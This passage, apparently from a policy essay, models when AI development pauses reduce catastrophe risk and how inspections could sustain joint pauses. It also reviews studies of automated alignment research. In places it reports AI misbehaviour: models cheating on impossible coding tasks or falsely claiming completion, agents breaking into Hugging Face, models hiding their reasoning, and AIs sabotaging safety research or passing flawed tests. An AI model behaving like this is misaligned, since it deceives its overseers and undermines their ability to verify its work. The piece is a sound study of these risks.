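Whether a pause reduces risk depends heavily on when it begins. Until about month 14.8 of the 18-month takeoff, a pause reduces risk even if the company uses all its compute to serve customers. At month 16 the company would have to devote about 8 percent of its compute to safety, and at month 16.5 about 31 percent. By month 17 even 100 percent would not be enough, because the AI is already very dangerous to run and little danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff, so a company that planned to stop near the end could easily stop too late.

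Gan also asks what it would take to meet a stricter standard than breaking even, in which the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent per company per month, or 0.0492 for three companies together. Running the final AI without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, 18 of takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both conditions.

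In one plan, which works as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of that value, the company does only safety research for a year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent at the lowest productivity the plan allows for. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor show that there isn't one.

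Nobody has measured how far a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so regulators can't be sure that the research is as productive as the example assumes. If they could be sure it was at least that productive, the cheapest plan of this kind would be much milder. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety alone, then put 40 percent of its compute into safety, 21 percent into capability and 39 percent into serving customers. It would lose about half the value of its services over the first two years, but only about 4 percent over the full five years.

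A ceiling on monthly risk can increase the total risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling takes more than four extra years, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is 95 percent, compared with 75 percent if it races. Each month is safer, but the risk accumulates over many more months. The increase is much smaller if Gan keeps the underlying danger of each AI fixed instead of adjusting it so that racing always carries a 75 percent risk. The chance of catastrophe is then 98 percent with racing and 99 percent under the ceiling.

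### Whether to pause early or late

Under Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, a company would save most of its lead for when AI can do most of the safety research. In Gan's basic example, however, a year's pause at the start reduces risk at least as much as one that begins later. With the compute from capability research moved to safety, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

That result assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that everything learned on weak AI still applies to strong AI. Gan relaxes both assumptions. If productivity triples over the takeoff period, starting the pause immediately is still best. If half the knowledge becomes useless, the best starting point moves only to month 2.1, and the gain from waiting is negligible. If both happen, the best starting point is month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead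 of 30 percent.

A gain of three percentage points from waiting is small, given how quickly a late pause becomes useless. But the speed-up may be more than threefold, since Greenblatt and Larsen expect a tripling even before Gan's takeoff period begins. A larger speed-up would strengthen the case for a late pause.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a different conclusion partly because he considers what is best for people alive today, whereas Gan's risk calculation leaves out the people who would die while waiting for the technology. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to human-level AI and pause briefly before they deploy it fully.

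So far the company's compute has mattered mainly for safety research, but it also keeps growing during a pause, so the company can move faster afterwards. In the example, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later spends less time running each dangerous generation of AI. Under the same assumption, a steady slowdown with the same maximum delay raises the risk by about five points, because the company spends longer at every level.

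The benefit of catching up quickly depends on Gan's assumption that a fast step to stronger AI is no more dangerous than a slow one. Many people who worry about a sudden restart believe that speed makes each step more dangerous. If they are right, an early pause in which researchers learned nothing could increase the risk.

### Why a leader pausing alone has about a year

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, six months behind the leader. This follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for the progress it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds less as the gap narrows. In the earlier formula, L/(1 − v), the rival always moves at full pace.

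Let G be the gap, a the follower's pace from its own research, and g the share of the gap that drafting closes each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

C = ln(1 + gG/a)/g

months. Suppose the follower is six months of progress behind and keeps up with the leader, making a fifth of its progress through its own research and four fifths through drafting. Then G = 6, a = 0.2 and g = 0.8/6, and C is about 12 months. The follower closes most of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. If it gets only half its pace from drafting, C falls to 8.3 months. The earlier illustration gave such a follower 12 months, because it lost half its pace as soon as the leader stopped.

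The 12-month catch-up time is therefore an input to Gan's model. Gan took it and a six-month lead from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then calculated how much drafting would make the two consistent. In the full version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, the follower has to get 81 percent of its initial progress from drafting. The simpler formula gives about 94 percent for a four-month lead and about 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

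Other evidence suggests less drafting than Gan assumes. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, and the follower does its own research as fast as if it had about a sixtieth (1.7 percent) of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have about a sixteenth, so they would do their own research at a quarter of the leader's pace. In a similar case that Gan models, with a pace of 0.27, the follower catches up in 9.1 months. A leader pausing alone might then have nine months rather than twelve.

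| Follower's progress that comes from drafting | Pace of its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. In the main example, halving the rate of drafting, for instance through better security, adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

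A leader that uses the whole year for safety research reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent, when both countries race, to 29 percent. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can stop the other country's. If both countries have to complete it safely, the pause reduces the chance only from 99 to 94 percent. This assumption affects the benefit of a unilateral pause more than any of Gan's others. The leader also restarts just as the follower catches up, so it has no margin for delay.

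Milder domestic rules can raise the risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. In the model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader only near the end and both countries then spend months running extremely capable AI. A rule that fixes capability research at 5 percent of compute and safety research at 25 percent throughout lowers the chance to 41 percent. This result counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for a limit on risk over fixed shares of compute, though a better-designed ceiling might do less harm than the simple one Gan tested.

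### Why inspections have to improve during a joint pause

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower would need less time to close it as the pause goes on, because compute in the model keeps doubling every six months. After two years each country has 16 times as much compute, which makes research four times as fast. A follower that breaks the agreement at that point catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The time falls by only about half, even though research is four times as fast, because more compute doesn't speed up drafting.

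Catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart. As catch-up time shrinks, cheating becomes more tempting unless inspectors detect it sooner. Gan uses a simple game theory model to calculate how much sooner they would need to detect it.

Each country values its survival at 1 and sole control of AI at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both race. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs for one country are then:

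| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Suppose now that inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of p times a month. The chance that a cheat escapes for the whole catch-up time C is e⁻ᵖᶜ. A cheat who escapes gets 3.2, and one who is discovered ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

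1.0 + 2.2e⁻ᵖᶜ ≤ 2.5, which gives pC ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.38.

Inspections cost each country 27p, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. The highest p either will pay for is therefore 1.5/27 = 0.056, or one discovery every 18 months on average. This is enough only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Slowest average discovery that still deters cheating | Would both countries pay for it? |
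|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The countries stop being willing to keep the agreement at month 18.9, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Halving the cost of inspections would let the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. Each month that the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months.

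At the start, the inspections in the table have only a 32 percent chance of discovering a cheat in time. That is enough that cheating isn't worthwhile with these payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. A government that wanted to hold the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would need inspections that discover a cheat in five months on average, a rate more than three times what the countries are willing to pay for.

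In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months with much more compute than the follower and still completes the takeoff period first. This follower therefore has a reason to cheat only if a temporary advantage is valuable in itself, as the game assumes, for example because the follower can use it for an attack.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation the chance is 80 percent. At that risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, and the follower knows it. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement is stable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. More fear of AI could therefore make an agreement harder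 to enforce at first, even though it gives both countries more reason to want one.

### Matched safety research and more equal rivals

In the main example, the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Gan considers an agreement that also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors checking that it does. Over a 36-month joint pause, this requirement cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

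The same cut lowers the 10 percent risk in the game to 6.8 percent and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This small gain makes cheating less attractive and makes each country willing to pay more for inspections. Together these effects extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, when the catch-up time falls to 5.4 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of inspections by more than 27 percent, which it might, since inspectors would have to judge whether research is really about safety.

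An agreement is harder to sustain if the countries are more alike. A follower that gets 61 percent of its progress from drafting, the case closest to the Institute for Progress's estimate of compute, would keep to the agreement only until month 8. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up so quickly that the agreement could not begin at the original cost of inspections.

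If the countries are equally capable, a country that cheats pulls ahead immediately. Gan then assumes that cheating succeeds only once that country has built a decisive lead. If building that lead takes the equivalent of the first 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If the equivalent of six months is enough, the agreement never starts.

This is a problem for Plan A, which would bring the two countries level before its five-year pause. The model's joint pause begins at a lower capability than Plan A's, so its figures in months don't apply directly to the plan. But the plan would still need inspections much cheaper or much faster than those in the main example.

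### Which inputs are assumed, and what changes if takeoff is slower

None of the important parameters comes from data on AI risk or safety research. When Gan fits a parameter, it is to one of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed, and under strict rules | 75% and 40% | Judgment |
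| Follower's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | Judgment |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed; close to the trend in training compute since the early 2010s |
| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the speed | Assumed |
| Danger in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumed |
| Payoffs and inspection costs in the game | As given above | Chosen for illustration |
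| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Share of the gap closed by drafting | 10.6% a month | Fitted to the follower's lag and catch-up time |

Gan repeats the main calculations with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time after 24 months of joint pause | 5.74 months | 5.80 months |
| Last month in which both countries would pay for inspections | 18.9 | 19.1 |
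| The same, with matched safety research | 25.5 | 31.7 |
| Longest pause by the leader alone | 12.0 months | 11.9 months |
| Best time to begin that pause | At once | Month 14.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe with that pause | 29% | 49% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause | 7% | 26% |
| Lowest productivity at which any plan could keep both promises | 57% | 50% |

The catch-up times barely change, but this is weaker support than it looks, because they depend largely on the initial catch-up time (12 months) and the growth rate of compute, which Gan left unchanged. The reductions in risk do change. A 24-month joint pause leaves almost four times as much risk as it did before, and the leader should now wait more than a year before pausing alone. The advice to pause at once therefore depends on a fast takeoff, at least when a rival is racing.

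The assumed 75 percent risk at full speed affects some results more than others. If the true risk is 25 percent or even 5, and regulators lower the ceiling in proportion, safety research still has to be at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. But at 25 percent the countries have much less to gain from a joint pause, and in the game with the simulated risks they would stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

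### What the models leave out

In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever governments do. If a treaty stopped the production of AI chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, which is an argument for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Under Plan A, compute would grow slightly faster than in the model. But the cheating country in the model runs its whole national programme in secret, whereas a covert project under Plan A would have only its hidden chips, which might not grow in number at all.

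In Gan's model, algorithms don't improve during a joint pause. If researchers kept finding better methods, openly or in secret, the catch-up time would fall even without new chips. Theft could cut it to almost nothing, but drafting in the model is gradual, so a follower never acquires the leader's AI overnight. The model also includes only two countries, so nobody outside the agreement can overtake both.

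Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm, and everyone knows how capable each country's AI is. In reality, a government might restart its programme because of a false alarm. The game also covers only one decision at a time, and Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since each country would have more to lose by cheating. Better inspection technology would also help, and two or three years might be long enough to develop it.

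The model's most optimistic assumption is that safety researchers never reach a wrong conclusion, though they may learn slowly or lose some of what they have learned as AI changes. If a misaligned AI sabotaged the research during a pause, as Greenblatt and Larsen fear, researchers would believe that m was high when it was close to zero or even negative, and the company would resume development because it thought its AI was safe.

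## What safety research can do with weeks, months, years or decades

In Gan's models, one number represents how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In practice, that speed depends on how much compute researchers have, whether they can study capable enough models, and how well the work is managed. It also depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence, because extra people or AIs don't shorten that part.

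### Work that has to happen in sequence

Suppose a research programme contains W months of work that any number of researchers can share. It also contains S months of steps that must follow one another, such as a training run, the analysis of its results and a second run based on that analysis. With n researchers, the programme takes

S + W/n months.

If a project has, for illustration, 6 months of sequential work (S) and 600 researcher-months of work that can be divided (W), 50 researchers need 18 months and 500 need 7.2. No number of researchers could finish it during a three-month pause. AI can shorten the sequential part somewhat by working faster than people, and more compute can shorten some experiments. But people still need time to understand a result before they rely on it.

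The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) and gives it as a reason to start early. He is less certain of this argument than of his others, because examples from business suggest that a couple of years' head start is usually enough.

Ord's main argument for waiting is that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find out that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that AI developers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time he was writing would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Training people, raising money and finding out which problems matter are more useful early on. He estimated that an hour spent attracting others to the cause could produce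 a hundred hours of work later.

When Ord wrote this, the median expert in one survey expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he recommended leaving most specialist research for later decades. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the time for that research has already come, and students who begin a doctorate now will finish too late to help. But Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work. For example, some could prepare for a pause next year while others train researchers for the 2030s.

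### How much AI labour compresses the work

The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

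For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the score with the other four. The rules forbade agents from copying answers from stronger models or training on test questions.

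The score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method had closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean across three to five tests so that an agent couldn't neglect any of them. With two tests, for example, a method that closes 16 percent of the gap on one and 36 percent on the other scores √(0.16 × 0.36), or 24 percent, while a method that closes half the gap on one and none on the other scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

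The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, even on a test they had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

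Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison gives the agents an advantage. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. But thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did only about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction.

A weaker model may also be able to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 percent on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

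AI agents did much worse at research that had no ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

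The human experts rejected both agents' work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about research. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the weaknesses that the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

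Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Neither study tested the unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration, so both may understate what AI can do now.

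The two results are compatible because AI can greatly speed up some parts of research while speeding up the whole much less. If AI makes a share p of the work almost instant and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten. How long a pause researchers need then depends almost entirely on the work AI can't do.

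### Weeks and months

In a few weeks, a company can repair known faults. OpenAI used its eleven-day pause in September to find and fix security flaws. A company could also use such a pause to tighten its monitoring or repeat safety tests after each repair. Anthropic's six-week delay would leave time for 21 consecutive 48-hour runs, like those of Chen and colleagues, on each of the ten faults.

Those runs need a reliable test for each fault, and nobody has tests for faults they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a test, but people would still have to check that the test measures the right thing. Repairing one fault can also make another worse. The study also didn't examine whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would probably want to do as soon as the pause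 ended.

With months, researchers can study deception in current models more thoroughly. They can train a model to deceive them, check whether their tests catch it, change the training or the tests, and try again. They can also prepare the tests of trustworthiness that Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap requires before a handoff. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for several days, so tests for them take at least that long. If one round of training and testing takes three weeks, a six-month pause allows eight rounds in sequence, while a two-week pause is too short for one.

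Chen and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as AI improves. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour to train. Harder faults will need longer experiments, while capability researchers may still get quick feedback. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability even if AI does both kinds of research, and a company would need a longer pause for each new generation of models.

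### Whether AI can do the hardest parts

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-led research could produce a dangerously wrong safety assessment even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a far more capable one.

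Training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to people. Any mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Researchers in most fields can correct such mistakes later, when an experiment fails or a product breaks. In alignment research, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a misaligned AI that nobody can stop.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. In similar tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. These false claims are easy to catch because the tasks have no solution, but a false claim to have solved an alignment problem would be much harder to detect.

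More research doesn't necessarily solve this, because different studies can share the same mistake. Suppose each of five tests has a 50 percent chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it about 3 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case all of them miss it. The chance that the AI passes every test becomes

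0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 ≈ 22 percent.

Five more tests of the same kind lower this only to 20 percent. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so a company could run thousands of tests during a pause and end up much more confident but barely safer. It would gain more from a test based on a different idea, if researchers had time to develop one.

*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* makes a stronger objection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for a government-led project that would use AI to solve alignment quickly. The response compares this to expecting a bureaucracy to invent several new fields and solve a "thirty-digit combination lock" within a handful of years.

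How hard such a lock is to open depends on the feedback it gives. If it clicks at each correct digit, 300 tries are enough, since there are ten possibilities for each of thirty digits. If it clicks only when all thirty are right, there are 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for any number of AIs to try. Chen and colleagues' agents got feedback on partial progress, like the clicks at each correct digit. Bowkis and colleagues worry about feedback that sometimes marks a wrong step as correct.

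Safety researchers disagree about how much of alignment is like this. In one online exchange, a researcher guessed that a very large and well-run programme of ordinary machine learning research could lower the risk of an AI takeover from 50 to 5 percent. The work would be done once powerful AI was available to help and to experiment on, and wouldn't need a deep theory of how AI works. A critic called the importance of such research a wild guess and thought a tenfold reduction impossible, because the methods would tend to fail together. The same arithmetic supports the critic, since if there is a 20 percent chance that all the methods rest on a false assumption, the programme can't lower a 50 percent risk below 10 percent.

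Plan A also depends on AI that can think well about questions whose answers nobody can easily check. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of AI 2040, one author accepts that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and won't necessarily happen by default, and wishes the group had thought about this more carefully. Plan A would address the problem mostly by giving many people years to work with AIs of roughly human ability before anyone relied on something smarter. At a 2026 meeting, leaders of AI safety organisations still disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

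### Years and decades

With several years, researchers could develop methods without the weaknesses of current ones. Separate teams could try to reproduce important results on different models, and could discover that a method fails before anyone depends on it. Governments could train inspectors and set up bodies to judge safety cases.

Greenblatt has proposed using such a period much as Plan A would. People would control expert-level AIs at first and rely on the AIs' judgement only later. He would want more than three years between that handoff and the need to build much more capable AI, and perhaps five to ten years for the whole dangerous period. The AIs could use the time to work on aligning their successors, or decide that the world needed longer.

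Another possibility is to help people keep up with AIs. Whole brain emulation would copy a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think as the person did. Emulated researchers could work as fast as AIs and check the AIs' work, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on the hardest questions. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen estimate, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years once fairly powerful AIs can help.

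The estimate also assumes an enormous effort, possibly costing trillions of dollars and backed by government powers. According to the roadmap, the method is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months. It might be feasible under a ten-year slowdown, but only if the AIs arrived early enough. In Plan A, expert-level AI appears in the mid-2030s, so three to five more years would use up nearly all the time left before 2040. Developers would also have to solve part of the alignment problem first, to be sure that the AIs weren't sabotaging the work.

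Decades would allow slower ways of enhancing human intelligence. The roadmap mentions enhancing adults' intelligence biologically but treats this as even more speculative than emulation. A method that works only before birth would take at least twenty years to produce a researcher, which is one reason supporters of a halt want it to last so long.

A long halt would also leave time for theory. The critic of the 50-to-5-percent estimate wants researchers to properly understand how to build an AI that does a limited task and nothing else. People can work on this now, without powerful AI, and the critic is baffled that most of the field has given up on it. Nobody can say how long it would take. Theory may suit a halt better than a shorter pause because partial progress on a proof doesn't make an AI proportionally safer, though it might still show researchers which methods can't work.

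### Whether to pause early or late, and who should run the pause

Ord's argument about nearsightedness supports pausing late, when researchers can see the danger more clearly and AI can do more of the research. One participant in a discussion of pausing would rather have one year with AI close to superintelligence than a hundred years of alignment research with today's AI. That preference makes sense only if such an AI does honest work and people can tell when it does.

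Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, thinks how well a late pause is managed matters much more than how long it lasts. If a government imposed one, he would prefer a year under Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris to three years under the average head of an AI company. He expects AIs to do most of the research, more than ten times as fast as humans would. A manager would have to decide which AIs to trust, interpret unclear evidence about their safety, protect them from theft, and improve them without making them more dangerous. Kwa thinks good management could speed up safety research more than tenfold, whereas making a pause ten times as long would take immense political effort.

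He illustrates the choice of AI with three hypothetical systems. The more capable systems do research faster but carry a higher risk of existential catastrophe each year. The last two columns of the table show what it would take to do 40 years of human-speed research with each system.

| AI used for the research | Speed compared with people | Risk per year | Pause needed | Risk during the pause |
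|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least capable | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| More capable | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Most capable | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

On these figures, length matters more than Kwa suggests. A manager with four years can do the same research at less than a sixth of the risk of a manager with one year. A bad manager might waste the extra time or use the most dangerous AI anyway, but even a good manager can't use the safest AI if the pause is too short.

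It may also be hard to choose who is in charge during a pause. A government that orders one would probably keep the existing company leaders or appoint officials. Anyone who wants better management would have to persuade the government to provide it, as well as to pause, unless the companies had already put capable safety researchers in senior positions.

Another participant rejects the comparison because they expect a pause of fixed length to end in human extinction no matter who runs it. If so, three years would be worth three times as much as one, only because people would live two years longer. This participant would prefer a pause that lasts until developers have aligned the AI. Kwa's view holds only if a well-run year has a reasonable chance of solving the problem.

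Kwa also thinks the evidence mostly rules out the main reason for pausing early, that AI might become seriously dangerous before it can speed up research much. A critic objected that the behaviour of current AI is weak evidence about an AI that could double the speed of alignment research. Kwa answered that AI's research skills were growing faster than its misalignment or its ability to carry out secret sabotage. He said he would reconsider if AI's research judgement stopped improving while misalignment grew more frequent or more serious.

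Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and employees have reported that some unreleased models hide their reasoning. At about the same time, AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall research by a factor of about 1.7. This weakens the case for assuming that AI will become very useful for alignment long before it becomes hard to control. It doesn't show that the danger has arrived first, since nobody knows whether those agents could have caused an existential catastrophe.

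Carlsmith wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" before they know whether they will need them, because even AIs that do most of the alignment research will need time to do it. A government that planned a late pause could then stop early if the danger came sooner than expected. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. But he disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively, because extra time is more useful if researchers know how to use it.

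### How the chance of success rises with lead time

One AI 2040 author suggests comparing plans on a curve that plots the chance that alignment succeeds against the years of lead time developers spend during the transition to superintelligence. The author thinks this chance is substantially higher with years or decades of lead time than with none, and that only someone who is sure present methods will fail should reject Plan A. The AI 2040 group set out to survey the thinkers it most respects on this question.

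The estimates that individuals have given are judgements, and they measure different things.

| Whose estimate | Time or effort assumed | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Chance of an AI takeover | About 50% |
| AI Futures Project, illustrative example | American companies race, or slow down for about a year | Chance of an AI takeover | 75% if they race, about 40% if they slow down |
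| Kokotajlo | Governments adopt Plan A, which lasts about ten years | Chance of total catastrophe | About 15% |
| Researcher in the online exchange | Very large, well-run safety programme of unstated length | Chance of an AI takeover | Falls from 50% to 5% |

These numbers aren't comparable enough to join into one curve. Christiano starts from a lower risk than the AI Futures Project's example, and the researcher doesn't say how long the programme would take. Kokotajlo's estimate includes catastrophes other than misalignment, and Plan A changes much more than the time available. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he doesn't expect people to have that time unless they slow down (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

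The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. Let R₀ be the risk with no lead time, m the yearly growth of safety knowledge, and c the share of the risk that no amount of the research can remove. After t years of lead time, the remaining risk is

R = R₀(c + (1 − c)e⁻ᵐᵗ).

Gan's models correspond to c = 0, although Gan also counts the danger of running AI during a pause, which this formula omits. The table shows the chance of success, 1 − R, for three illustrative cases that all start with an 80 percent risk.

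| Lead time | Research halves the risk every year | The same, but half the risk can't be removed | Research halves the risk every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 33% | 26% | 21% |
| 1 year | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 years | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | Over 99% | 60% | 60% |
| 30 years | Over 99% | 60% | 90% |

If research halves the risk every year, even a careful company with a three-month lead can do a lot of good, and Amodei's extra year or two could solve most of the problem. If halving the risk takes ten years, company slowdowns achieve very little, and only a long agreement between governments is likely to be enough. In the middle case, the first two years help considerably, but after that researchers need a new approach more than extra time.

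The second and third cases give the same 60 percent chance after ten years, but in the second a longer pause is useless unless researchers change their methods, whereas in the third another twenty years would remove most of the remaining risk. A survey with questions only about a ten-year slowdown couldn't distinguish these cases. It would also need to cover how quickly experts expect research to reduce the risk and which problems they think more time can't solve.

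Chen and colleagues' results show rapid progress on measurable faults, which resembles the first case. But Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers suggest that AI can't yet provide the new approaches needed in the second. Researchers could learn more by testing whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. If the methods keep failing, a pause of a few months probably won't be enough, however many AIs work on the problem.
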